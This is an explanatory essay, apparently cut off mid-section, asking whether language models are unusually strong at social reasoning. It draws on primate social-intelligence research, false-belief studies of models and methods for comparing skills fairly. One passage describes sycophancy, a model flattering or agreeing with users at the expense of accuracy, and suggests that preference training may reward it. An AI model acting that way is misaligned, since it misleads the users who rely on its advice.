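# Are language models unusually good at social reasoning compared with their other skills?

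## What is being asked, and what is the social intelligence hypothesis?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to write new text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People wrote most of the text the models learn from, and much of it is about other people, including what they want, why they quarrel and how to persuade them. It is therefore a fairly common idea that language models should be better at reading, pleasing and influencing people than at other things. A related idea in evolutionary psychology, the social intelligence hypothesis, holds that primate intelligence, especially human intelligence, evolved mainly to handle the demands of living in groups.

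The claim about models is that they rank higher on social ability than their rank on other abilities would predict. A high score on a test of emotional understanding does not by itself support this, because the same model may score just as high in law and chemistry. Outscoring people is not enough either, because a model that outscores 80% of adults at judging feelings and 95% at algebra is relatively weak socially on this measure.

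In 2024, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chatbot model, could solve false-belief tasks but often miscounted the r's in "strawberry" as two instead of three. This contrast shows why people suspect that language models are disproportionately good at social reasoning. Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test whether someone can predict the behaviour of a person who believes something untrue. For example, Anna puts her chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room, and her brother moves it to a cupboard. The correct answer is that Anna will look first in the drawer, because she does not know about the move.

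The contrast is striking, but two questions picked for their contrast are weak evidence about a whole range of abilities. A language model receives text in chunks that are often longer than a letter, so it never directly sees the spelling. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes a taxonomy of mental abilities for testing AI systems, treats trouble with spelling as a flaw of perception. By that classification, the strawberry error is closer to a failure of perception than of reasoning. The chocolate story is a textbook item, and a model may have seen many near copies of it, so a correct answer may overstate the model's social reasoning.

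### What counts as social cognition

Social cognition means working out what other people perceive, believe, want and feel, and choosing how to act towards them accordingly. Burnell and colleagues define it similarly, as interpreting social information and responding appropriately, and divide it into social perception, theory of mind and social skills. Social perception is reading cues such as faces, tone of voice and posture. Theory of mind is reasoning about other people's mental states, including their beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions. Social skills include knowing and following norms, cooperating, negotiating, deceiving and persuading.

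Emotion reading falls into more than one of these categories. Hearing that a voice is strained takes social perception, while working out that the speaker is ashamed, and of what, takes theory of mind. A written test can assess the second skill but hardly the first. The taxonomy has no separate entry for keeping up a relationship over months, though this plainly belongs to the subject. It requires remembering what a friend said months earlier, noticing when they have gone quiet, and knowing when to leave them alone.

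The chocolate story also shows that social cognition depends on other abilities. Someone who forgets who was in the room will get the story wrong, however well they understand people. Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties, including memory, attention and reasoning, and class social cognition as a composite that combines them. A model's social scores should therefore rise whenever its memory or reasoning improves, and the question is whether they rise more than that general improvement explains.

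The same paper distinguishes a system's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do). The distinction matters more for social behaviour than for skills like arithmetic. One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A model that flatters a user may have accurately read what that user wants to hear, or it may flatter everyone, and we can't tell which from the reply alone. Similarly, a model that declines to manipulate anybody may still be very capable of it.

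A model's capabilities and propensities both depend on how developers train it, usually in three stages. In pretraining, the model reads vast amounts of text and learns to predict the next piece of it, adjusting its internal numbers after each error. It gets most of its knowledge this way. In preference training, people, or models that imitate their judgments, compare possible answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind rated higher. Because this stage rewards human approval directly, it may be a source of both tact and flattery. The third stage is a form of reinforcement learning that uses tasks whose results a program can check, such as sums or pieces of code. A program can't verify in the same way that a condolence letter is kind. Developers mix and repeat the stages, but mathematics and coding still have a source of improvement that social skill mostly lacks.

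### Why would group life make anyone clever?

The hypothesis began with the American primatologist Alison Jolly, who studied ring-tailed lemurs in Madagascar. In 1966 she proposed in *Science* that primates' social behaviour mattered as much to the development of intelligence as tool making and hunting, according to The Scientist's *Esteemed Primatologist Dies*. Ten years later the British psychologist Nicholas Humphrey reached a similar view, apparently without knowing her paper. He added a postscript to *The social function of intellect* (Humphrey, 1976) crediting Jolly with having anticipated several of his points.

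Humphrey was puzzled that apes in laboratories solve problems that seem to have no counterpart in the wild, since natural selection should not maintain abilities that far exceed what an animal's life demands. He had spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains, where they seemed to lead the simplest life of any animal in the forest, with plentiful food, few predators and a lot of sleep. He did not see even chimpanzees' tool use as reasoning, because a chimpanzee fishing for termites with a stick has learned the technique by trial and error or by copying. The researcher Geza Teleki tried it himself and found no way of working out in advance which probe would work or how to move it. On Humphrey's account, practical life mostly requires knowledge and seldom requires what he calls creative intelligence, the ability to infer what will follow from an unfamiliar combination of events.

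Humphrey argues that animals do need this intelligence to deal with other members of their group. His example is Robinson Crusoe, whose real difficulties began when Man Friday arrived. A social animal gains from keeping the group together and also from outmanoeuvring others within it. It has to plan on evidence that is "ephemeral, ambiguous and liable to change", partly because of its own actions. Humphrey compares this to chess, where each move allows several replies, each reply allows several answers, and the player must look ahead. Because the opponents belong to the same breeding population, any heritable gain in cunning also spreads and raises the standard that the next generation has to meet.

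Humphrey was writing about primates, but two of his claims bear on machines. He believes the intelligence that evolved for dealing with companions is essentially the one that later produced philosophy and science, and he suggests that a good laboratory test of social skill should also test high-level intelligence in general. If so, social ability and general ability should rise together, which is not what the idea of disproportionate social strength predicts. He also says that the subject of such a test must pursue a goal while conditions keep changing in response to its own behaviour, perhaps against a computer-driven "social robot", so a questionnaire would not qualify.

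In 1988 the psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten edited a book on the subject, *Machiavellian Intelligence*, whose title emphasized the less friendly side of group life, such as manipulation, deception and shifting alliances. It also included a chapter by Katharine Milton that later authors cite for the rival view that foraging drove primate intelligence. The hypothesis still lacked quantitative evidence. Humphrey had conceded that biologists had no agreed measure of either social complexity or intelligence, and that wolves and orangutans seemed not to fit the hypothesis well.

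In 1992, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar used a species' average group size as a proxy for social complexity and its neocortex ratio as a proxy for intelligence. The ratio is the size of the neocortex, a brain region involved in processing information and learning, divided by the size of the rest of the brain. Across primates, species with larger groups tended to have higher neocortex ratios, but the ratio showed no relationship with the share of fruit in the diet. Extending the trend to humans gives a natural group size of about 150, known as Dunbar's number. Critics have disputed that figure. In *Robin Dunbar Explains Why His Number Still Counts*, Dunbar (2021) responds to a reanalysis from Stockholm by objecting to its regression method, which assumes that researchers know brain sizes exactly and gives too shallow a slope when they don't. The hypothesis doesn't depend on the number 150,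 but it would be harder to defend without the correlation.

### Toddlers against apes

A correlation between group size and brain size doesn't show which skills the extra brain tissue provides. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested skills directly. They gave the same battery of tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year and were years away from starting school. Every participant took all 16 tasks, which required three to five hours of testing over several days.

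Three of the battery's six scales concerned the physical world. Participants had to find a reward after the experimenter moved it, pick the larger of two amounts, or work out from a rattle which cup held something. The other three covered learning from a demonstration, understanding and producing communicative gestures, and theory of mind, which for young children and apes meant following a gaze and grasping what someone was trying and failing to do. If humans have more general intelligence than apes, the children should lead by about the same margin on all six scales. Herrmann and colleagues favoured the cultural intelligence hypothesis, an extension of the social intelligence hypothesis. They propose that young humans have special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and use them to acquire everything else their culture knows, including mathematics. If so, the children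 should lead on the social tasks and roughly match the apes on the physical ones.

| Average share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks overall** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks overall** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
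| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The results are close to the prediction, and the design is right for a comparative claim because the same individuals did both kinds of task. The groups differed in one domain but tied in the other, and without that tie the children's 74% would mean little.

Still, the contrast between the social and physical domains is less clear in the individual tasks. The social figure is an average of three scales, and much of the gap comes from social learning, which had just three trials. Without that scale, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 points to 20. On one social task, pointing at a cup to get the reward, the three species did equally well. The physical tie is also partly a result of averaging. On a task with a single trial, using a stick to pull in a reward, chimpanzees succeeded 74% of the time and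 children 23%. Without that task, the children lead on causality by about 80% to 63%, and on the physical domain as a whole by about five points, which is still far less than their 38-point social lead.

Herrmann and colleagues also noticed the causality results, which led them to suggest an alternative to their own hypothesis. Humans may be distinguished by an ability to understand hidden causes of any kind, including other people's mental states. They also concede that humans built and ran the tests, that experts might dispute the choice of social tasks, and that guessing could succeed on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones. Because of the guessing, the scores can be safely compared only between species within a domain, so the chimpanzees' 68% on physical tasks and 36% on social ones don't prove that they are worse with companions than with objects.

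Domestic dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical problems and better on some social ones, as one might expect of animals bred to live with people, but their social skill seems to be narrow. Scientific American's *How Specific Are The Social Skills of Dogs?* describes a 2009 experiment in which Victoria Wobber and Brian Hare let 24 dogs and 22 chimpanzees learn where a treat was, then switched the location. For some animals the two hiding places were bowls, and for others they were the fists of two different people. The chimpanzees adapted better to the switch when people held the treats, but the dogs did not, even though dogs are good at following a pointing finger. Being easy for humans to work with is evidently different from social reasoning in general, and it would be a mistake to assume the two go together in a chatbot.

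### Was it fruit after all?

*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) challenged the correlation between group size and brain size. It used a much larger sample of species than earlier studies and newer family trees, which matter because related species resemble each other by descent and so are not independent data points. After controlling for body size and ancestry, it found that diet predicted brain size but several measures of sociality did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters.

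Alex DeCasien explains in *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size* that conflicting earlier findings prompted the study. One paper had found the largest brains in monogamous species, another in species where several males and several females live and mate together, and both presented their result as confirmation of the social account. The social account is uncomfortably flexible if both results can support it. The dietary alternative also has a plausible mechanism. Fruit ripens in scattered places at particular times and often has a tough skin, so finding and opening it may require memory and ingenuity. It also provides the energy that a large brain burns. The dietary account directly challenges Humphrey's argument, which depends on practical life being intellectually undemanding.

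The first reply is that diet is the wrong kind of explanation. Susanne Shultz and Robin Dunbar had already accepted that diet correlates with brain size, but they thought the correlation reflected a limit on energy. On their view, rich food makes a large brain possible but isn't the reason it evolved. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, develop this into a general scheme that sorts the rival accounts into causes, consequences and constraints. The distinction is sensible, but a correlation between fruit-eating and brain size can't show whether diet is a cause or a constraint. DeCasien also allowed a role for social life, saying in ZME Science that diet may have enlarged brains first and made larger groups possible, which then drove further growth.

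Powell, Isler and Barton reported a result more damaging to all sides in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*. They ran the same analysis on two large datasets and, like DeCasien and colleagues, found little sign of a group-size effect. Home-range size was a better predictor, appearing in all seven of the best-fitting models, while group size appeared in two. But the results changed when they switched datasets, even with the same species and brain measurements. When they restricted the data to the species in an older collection of brain measurements, group size returned to the best model. The behavioural and ecological variables also added little to what body size already explained. Body size alone accounted for 77% of the variation in brain size in one dataset and 73% in the other, and adding all five variables raised this to 80% and 75%. Powell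 and colleagues doubt that anyone should infer what selection favoured from correlations like these, and their results support that doubt.

Dunbar still defends the hypothesis. In *The social brain hypothesis* (2024), he calls the link between group size and neocortex extremely robust, and in *Four errors and a fallacy*, he and Shultz blame the dispute largely on conceptual mistakes. One of their objections is strong. The original claim concerned the neocortex, while the critics mostly measured whole brains, for which data on many more species exist. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures could give different answers. Shultz and Dunbar add in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (2022) that most social and ecological traits of primates vary together along a single dimension. If so, a regression may be unable to separate the effects of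 diet and social life. In his latest analysis, reported in AZoLifeSciences' *New Analysis Supports Brain Lag Hypothesis in Primate Evolution* (2026), Dunbar finds that in some lineages brain size lagged behind body size, caught up and then overshot. He considers this consistent with large groups forming as a defence against predators and selecting for larger brains. It may well be, but the pattern alone does not show what the extra brain was for.

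The strong version of the hypothesis, that social life was the main driver of primate brain size, is contested and may be impossible to settle with this kind of data. The more modest finding that small children are much better than apes at learning from and communicating with others doesn't depend on that claim.

### Two predictions for machines

One can get opposite forecasts for AI out of this literature, depending on which further assumption one adds.

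The first assumption comes from robotics. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or do intelligence tests at an adult level, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and people do both without knowing how, so engineers have no procedure to copy. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people do it slowly, in steps they can write down. People reason about each other as effortlessly as they see. If Humphrey is right and social reasoning is the most demanding thing primate evolution produced, machines should master it late, well after mathematics and chess.

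There is reason to doubt this forecast. Moravec was writing about vision and movement, and his argument depends on how long ago a skill evolved. Primate social life is old, but Herrmann and colleagues think that the distinctively human social skills probably had not yet developed in *Homo erectus* one to two million years ago. That is recent by Moravec's standards, so his argument would place these skills closer to algebra than to vision.

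The second assumption is that a machine doesn't have to repeat evolution if it can learn from the results. People have always written about each other, and language models train on their novels, letters, advice columns and comment-section arguments. Humphrey remarked that much of the best work on social interaction was literature in the ordinary sense, and put Aesop and Dickens alongside professional researchers. If this writing contains enough of the skill, models should learn social reasoning early, perhaps before abilities that appear less in text. Herrmann's toddlers needed social skills first to get at their culture's knowledge, whereas a language model gets that knowledge in bulk from its training data.

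The two forecasts differ most over written questions about other people's situations, where the record should help most. They differ less over live dealings, because each party's next move depends on the other's last one, and a transcript preserves only the moves people made. A model could therefore become good at judging quarrels before it becomes good at settling them. Both forecasts could also be wrong, and social skill could keep pace with everything else, as one would expect if Humphrey's single general intelligence had an artificial counterpart.

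None of these outcomes would do much to settle the argument about primates. The social intelligence hypothesis is about what natural selection favoured in animals with bodies, rivals and offspring, and language models have no such history. A model with superb social skills would not show that primate brains grew because of group life, and models might be socially gifted even if eating fruit completely explained primate brains. AI results could bear indirectly on a narrower part of Humphrey's case, the claim that social life demands intelligence of the highest order, because that claim is about how difficult the task is for anyone or anything that performs it. If a system with mediocre reasoning could negotiate successfully over many rounds with people trying to outwit it, the claim would look doubtful.

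## Why might training on human text favour social skills?

The forecast that language models would develop social skills early depends on human writing containing enough examples of those skills for a model to learn them. But pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text, whatever the text is about. The case for a social advantage therefore needs a link between predicting text well and keeping track of what people know and want.

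### How prediction can reward tracking beliefs

At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Training then penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is measured in bits, so giving that piece a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of one bit, 0.25 gives two bits, and 1 gives zero.

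*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) includes a false-belief test in which Sean puts his book in a box and goes to the kitchen. While he is away, Anna moves the book to a basket. Sean comes back and "goes to get the book from the", where the next word is "box". A model that tracks objects but not beliefs might give "box" and "basket" a probability of 0.5 each, since the book has been in both. A model that also registers Sean's absence might give "box" 0.9. The loss on that word is one bit for the first model and about 0.15 bits for the second, so taking Sean's absence into account reduces it by about 0.85 bits.

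The average improvement is smaller, because stories don't always go as expected. If "box" does come next 90% of the time, the second model's loss is 0.15 bits in those cases and 3.3 bits in the others. Its average loss is 0.47 bits, about half a bit lower than the first model's.

The same reasoning applies to dialogue. If Sean asks where his book has gone, Anna's most likely reply depends on whether she moved it to tidy up or to trick him, so a model that has inferred her motive will predict her next line better. Nobody has to teach the model about beliefs or motives, as long as representing them lowers the penalty for poor predictions across many such passages.

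But averaged over the story's nearly 80 words, tracking Sean's belief reduces the prediction loss by only about a hundredth of a bit per word, whereas grammar helps predict almost every word. A model would therefore probably learn grammar first and beliefs much later, and it might rely on any simpler cue that predicts the same word.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) applies the argument to writers as well as characters. If a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", predicting the rest means guessing what else a person with that belief would believe. Andreas claims that models sometimes infer rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the writer and of the people mentioned, and that these representations affect what the models write.

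Andreas demonstrates this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. A simple classifier could identify the type of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state partway through an article. Starting the network in the average state for the first type made it produce that type's statements 89% of the time. Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether a reviewer was pleased, and it predicted good and bad ratings with 92% accuracy, although the network had not been given any ratings. Setting that unit high or low changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

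Both experiments support the basic mechanism, since each network learned a hidden fact about writers only because it helped with prediction. But these facts are crude, and sorting writers by the statements they endorse seems closer to recognising a genre than to working out that Sean has been misled.

Plastic Labs, an AI company, puts the idea more boldly in a short note, which says that for language models, predicting humans is "literally their core function". The company argues that training text is full of people reasoning about other people, so models get better at such reasoning by reading it, much as reading is associated with better theory of mind in humans. The note offers no measurements, and it conflates predicting what people write with predicting what they do. Someone who had read every published apology would know how people usually word them, but might still have little idea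 whether a particular person was about to apologise.

### What the page leaves out

Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) argue in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* that ordinary text is poorly suited to teaching social skills. Models train mostly on what the paper calls static text, such as books, news and encyclopedia articles, which people write for a general audience. Writers leave out what they expect readers to know already, and much of that is social. For example, few people write that a guest who keeps checking the time wants to go home. Text also leaves out the wording that people considered and rejected. If you ask where Taylor lives and hear "somewhere in the U.S.", the speaker probably doesn't know or doesn't want to tell you, but you can infer this only because a more exact answer was possible.

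People talking in person can also use gaze, tone of voice and timing. A pause before "I'm fine" can reverse its meaning, and most transcripts omit the pause. Feedback may be the largest gap in training on text. Children learn to talk among people who look hurt, laugh or ask what they meant, while a model in pretraining addresses no one and so gets no such reactions.

Writers make up for some of this. Novelists describe glances and pauses because the reader can't see them, and in a forum argument the offended person usually answers back. The Pile, a public collection of training text described in *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), includes film subtitles, chat logs and emails from the energy company Enron. A model can learn from these how other people's remarks were received, but training on text doesn't let it make its own remarks and see how people respond.

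Sap and colleagues backed their argument with tests of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. It scored 55% on SocialIQa, a set of three-option questions about everyday situations, which was more than 30 points below people. It did worse on questions about other people in a situation than on questions about the main character. When the question said that Aubrey was earning extra money by babysitting Tracey's children, GPT-3 answered that Tracey would want to save up for a vacation, which is what Aubrey might want. Sap and colleagues suspect this comes from stories, which tend to describe the inner life of one protagonist.

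On ToMi, a set of computer-generated false-belief stories, GPT-3 scored at most 60% on questions about what characters believed, where guessing gives 50%. It scored 90–100% on questions about where objects really were or had been. The belief questions are harder for anyone, because they require the facts plus an inference about who saw what, so the gap is not a clean comparison of social and non-social skill.

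These scores are now out of date. In a March 2023 update, Sap and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 79% on SocialIQa, within ten points of people, but only 59% on ToMi's belief questions. They had doubted that larger models alone would solve the problem. The SocialIQa result doesn't prove them wrong, because GPT-4's training also went beyond text prediction. OpenAI had also acknowledged that GPT-4's training data contained items from a test collection that includes SocialIQa.

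### Text is also full of mathematics

Even if text teaches social reasoning well, models wouldn't be unusually good at it, because text also teaches the other things people write about. The Pile, a training dataset, contains only about a quarter more film subtitles than mathematics exercises, and it also has a lot of computer code and scientific writing.

The prediction argument applies equally well to arithmetic. After "347 × 26 =", a model that can predict only that the answer has four digits must spread its probability over 9,000 numbers, for a loss of about 13 bits. A model that can multiply has almost no loss. The reduction is about 15 times the one from tracking Sean's belief. Which skill develops first should depend on how often each one helps, how much it reduces the loss and how hard it is to learn, so an abundance of social text isn't by itself a reason to expect uneven skills.

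The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024) argues in *Language and Thought* that language models can reason about many subjects, including number, location and other people's goals, because language is so compressed. A 30-second video at the quality of a poor video call takes up nearly as much storage as *War and Peace*, and most of the video is detail that isn't needed for inference. If compression is the reason, training on text should improve social reasoning along with everything else. But Rothschild compares language models with AI systems that lack language, so his evidence can't show whether text favours some subjects over others.

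Andreas's point about writers is the best reason to expect a social advantage. Nearly every document has an author who believes certain things and wants something from the reader, while only some documents contain sums. Social inference might therefore help a model predict a much larger share of the text than arithmetic does, though how much it helps has to be tested.

### How far does exposure to language go?

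Trott and colleagues wrote the story about Sean to test how much false-belief reasoning a learner could get from language alone. Some psychologists think children develop it partly by hearing words such as "know" and "think", and a language model is a useful test case because it learns from little other than language. The researchers made 192 passages from 12 basic stories. In half of them the character watches the object move, so a model that always chose the original place would score only 50%. They also balanced which place the passage mentioned first and which it mentioned last.

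GPT-3 chose the right place 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. Whether the character had seen the move also affected people's answers beyond what GPT-3's probabilities could account for. Trott and colleagues conclude that exposure to language explains some of the human ability and that something else explains the rest. GPT-3 had been trained on more than 200 billion words, about 2,000 times as many as a ten-year-old has heard.

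Two details complicate the comparison. The human figure excludes the many participants who failed simple questions about where the object had been. Accuracy among everyone who named one of the two places was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. The GPT-3 figure is also a generous measure of the effect of language exposure, because that version had received extra training in following instructions. A version with pretraining alone gives a better estimate. When the researchers had models produce the missing word, the pretrained version scored 60.4%, compared with 73.4% for the instruction-trained one.

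In a follow-up study, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the same passages to 41 models that anyone can download. Only 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models again reached 74.5%. A tenfold increase in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, was associated with an accuracy gain of about eight percentage points. These models are small by current standards, so the scores are weak evidence about today's best systems. But some of their developers also publish the training data and saved copies from different stages of training, which lets researchers watch the ability develop.

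*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) uses such copies to compare two families of models. The Pythia models stayed at chance whatever their size. Of the three OLMo 2 models tested, which had trained on roughly ten times as much text, the two larger ones improved late in pretraining and the smallest did not. Success seems to require both a large model and a lot of text. The models generally learned to report plain facts, such as who had moved the object, before they could handle beliefs.

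OLMo 2 learned grammar well before it could reason about false beliefs. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that the model scored above 80% on a grammar test after 0.05% of its training text, but did better than chance on false-belief tests only after 12.5%. The paper describes this as about 25 times longer, though the two percentages imply 250 times. Either way, we would expect this order if learning grammar reduces prediction error on almost every word, while tracking a character's belief helps predict only one word in a story.

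The models also found a cheaper cue. Half of the passages end with a phrase like "Sean goes to get the book from the", and half with one like "Sean thinks the book is in the". The wording shouldn't affect the answer, but for the OLMo 2 model with 13 billion parameters it mattered enormously. Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured these accuracies at the end of its pretraining:

| | "goes to get the book from the" | "thinks the book is in the" |
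|---|---|---|
| Sean did not see the move | 54% | 94% |
| Sean saw the move | 90% | 19% |

The 94% is not good evidence of excellent theory of mind, given the 19% below it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the word "thinks" itself pushes the model towards attributing a mistaken belief to someone. English speakers tend to say that someone "thinks" something when it is doubtful or false, and "knows" it when it is true. Learning this pattern helps a model predict text, whether or not it has kept track of who was in the room.

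To test this, the researchers took a smaller OLMo 2 model and calculated how its internal state differed between the two wordings. Adding that difference to the model's state as it read the "goes to get" stories made it favour the original location more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The 2026 study by Trott and colleagues found that people lean the same way when they read "thinks", so the bias doesn't prove that a reader lacks theory of mind, though people are still more accurate overall. Rivière and colleagues found another problem with the 13-billion-parameter model that is harder to excuse. Its answers about the character who moved the object shifted with what the other character knew, even though the one who moved it always knows where it is.

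Pretraining might also supply abilities that appear only after further training. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) compared four base models, which had only been pretrained, with seven models also trained to follow instructions. They gave similar tests to 73 children aged seven to ten. The tests covered false beliefs, non-literal remarks such as white lies and sarcasm, and nested thoughts such as "Helen thought Sam did not believe that she knew". No base model matched the children overall, but some of the largest instruction-tuned models beat them, with GPT-4 well ahead.

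The larger instruction-tuned models did well on newly written stories about sarcasm and white lies, but even GPT-4 scored below the children on new versions of the harder false-belief stories. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that books and forums contain a lot of irony, while following who saw what depends more on being in a situation. This fits the idea that models are best at learning the social skills that people put into writing.

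They explain the gap between base and instruction-tuned models by saying that instruction training rewards cooperative communication, as other people do when a child is learning to talk. That may be part of the reason, though such training can also reward agreeing with the user. The comparison is also confounded, because the models differed in size and maker, and because base models tend to continue a question instead of answering it, so the researchers had to turn the questions into sentences for them to complete. The OLMo 2 studies avoid much of this by following the same model through its training and comparing the probabilities it gives the two places. Later training did help the 13-billion-parameter model with false beliefs when the passage didn't say "thinks". But Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that, across the OLMo 2 models, it mostly left accuracy unchanged or lowered it when the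 character had seen the move.

### Changing what the model reads

These studies vary the size of the model, the amount of text or the later training, but a direct test of the mechanism would vary the kind of text. Liu and colleagues came close to this when they trained 64 models of one billion parameters on different blends of the Pile to find the best mix of training sources. Scores on HellaSwag, which asks how a description of an everyday event continues, ranged from 33.0% to 43.4%, while scores on SocialIQa ranged only from 32.4% to 33.9%. Guessing on SocialIQa gives 33.3%, so all 64 models were in effect guessing, and their similar scores are not evidence that the kind of text has little effect on social reasoning.

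*Domain2Vec* (2025) reports a similar comparison that includes models scoring above chance. At the largest model size, scores across six blends of training data ranged from 38.7% to 41.1% on SocialIQa and from 37.5% to 43.6% on HellaSwag. The SocialIQa scores varied less, but the researchers chose the blends for general performance, and none isolates text about people.

In *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024), researchers gave a pretrained model extra training on stories, deliberately varying the share that required theory of mind (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). The model needed a high share to do well on the ToMi test. The main model gained 27 points on ToMi and on one similar test, but little or nothing on three others, so the skill may not have transferred far. The stories were also purpose-built, so the results are weak evidence of what a model learns from novels and forum threads.

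Nobody appears to have published an experiment that directly tests whether social text improves social skills more than other skills. Such an experiment would pretrain otherwise identical models on equal amounts of text, but exclude fiction, letters, dialogue and forum threads for some of them. It would then test every model on social and non-social tasks before any later training, since training on checkable answers could separately improve mathematics and coding. If social text has a special effect, removing it should lower the social scores much more than the others. The experiment would be expensive because the models would have to be large enough to beat guessing. It also couldn't remove all social text, because even mathematics forums contain social exchanges, such as people asking for help. Kouwenhoven and colleagues call for a narrower version that removes only the standard false-belief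 stories from pretraining, which would help to show how far models have learned a formula from them.

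## How can social skill be compared fairly with other skills?

A language model that scores 90% on a test of social understanding and 60% on a mathematics test isn't necessarily better at social reasoning than at mathematics, because both scores depend on how hard the questions are. If the social test consists of stories like the one about Anna's chocolate and the mathematics test comes from an olympiad, most educated adults would show the same gap or a larger one.

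A test's design can greatly affect scores. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, came out in early 2025, when chatbots already scored above 90% on popular tests. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on it, and OpenAI's stronger o1 model scored 8%. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) explains that the test's makers intended the low scores because they wanted to measure what AI could not yet do.

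A fair comparison also needs the same scoring rule for both skills. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on elementary questions that most people can answer. The top five models were right 96–98% of the time on single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer a question and its close variants correctly on every attempt. If a social test were scored by the lenient rule and a mathematics test by the strict one, models that were equally good at both would look better at social reasoning.

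A fair comparison therefore needs a common scale. There are at least four ways to get one, and they can give different answers.

### Standing against people

One option is to compare the model with people who took the same tests:

z = (model score − human mean) / human standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how widely people's scores spread around their average. A z of 0 means that the model matches the average person, and a z of 1 puts it one standard deviation above. If people's scores follow a bell curve, z also gives a percentile, the share of people the model outscores. The numbers in this example are invented:

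| | Social test | Mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| Average human score | 95% | 40% |
| Human standard deviation | 3 points | 20 points |
| Model's score | 98% | 90% |
| z | (98 − 95) / 3 = 1.0 | (90 − 40) / 20 = 2.5 |
| Percentile | about 84th | about 99th |

The model's raw score is eight points higher on the social test, but it compares less well with people on that test. By this measure, its social skill is relatively weak.

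The social test in the example has a serious ceiling effect, though. It is so easy that most test-takers score near the maximum, which hides differences in their ability. A perfect score would give a z of only 1.67, or about the 95th percentile, while a perfect score in mathematics would give a z of 3, so even a flawless model would look weaker at social reasoning. The social result is also sensitive to single questions. If each test has 100 questions, one fewer correct answer on the social test would move the model to the 75th percentile and one more would move it to the 91st, while one question in mathematics would hardly matter. Scores that bunch up near the maximum don't follow a bell curve either, so it would be safer to count how many people the model beat than to calculate the percentile from z.

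The result also depends on which people took the tests. If the mathematics scores came from university students who averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 12, the model's z-score in mathematics would be 0.83, about the 80th percentile. The model would then rank higher in social skill than in mathematics, although it hasn't changed. The best way to avoid this problem is to give both tests to the same participants, as Herrmann and colleagues did with toddlers and apes.

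Ranking a model against people measures a task's difficulty by how hard people find it. If the social intelligence hypothesis is right, people are unusually good at social reasoning, and a model would need a lot of skill just to match the average person. A middling percentile could then reflect people's skill more than the model's weakness.

### Three other yardsticks

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and a single dimension, the general factor, accounts for most of the differences between them. Researchers can use it to predict a model's social score and then see how far the real score departs from the prediction:

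predicted social score = a + b × general score

residual = actual social score − predicted social score

Here a and b come from fitting a line to the scores of many models. If the line is 40 + 0.5 × general score, a model with a general score of 80 should get 80 on the social test. If it gets 86, its residual is +6. The method assumes that the relationship is close to a straight line. This fails near the social test's maximum score, where the strongest models can't improve much and so seem to fall behind. The general score also has to come from non-social tests, because otherwise social scores are partly used to predict themselves.

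Residuals from an ordinary regression line always average zero across the models used to fit it, so they can't show that language models as a group are socially strong. They can show that one model is more socially able than others of similar general ability. To assess the whole group, researchers would have to fit the line to people's scores, as a human baseline, and check whether models score above it.

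Another approach is to compare how fast the skills improve:

rate of improvement = (later score − earlier score) / years between them

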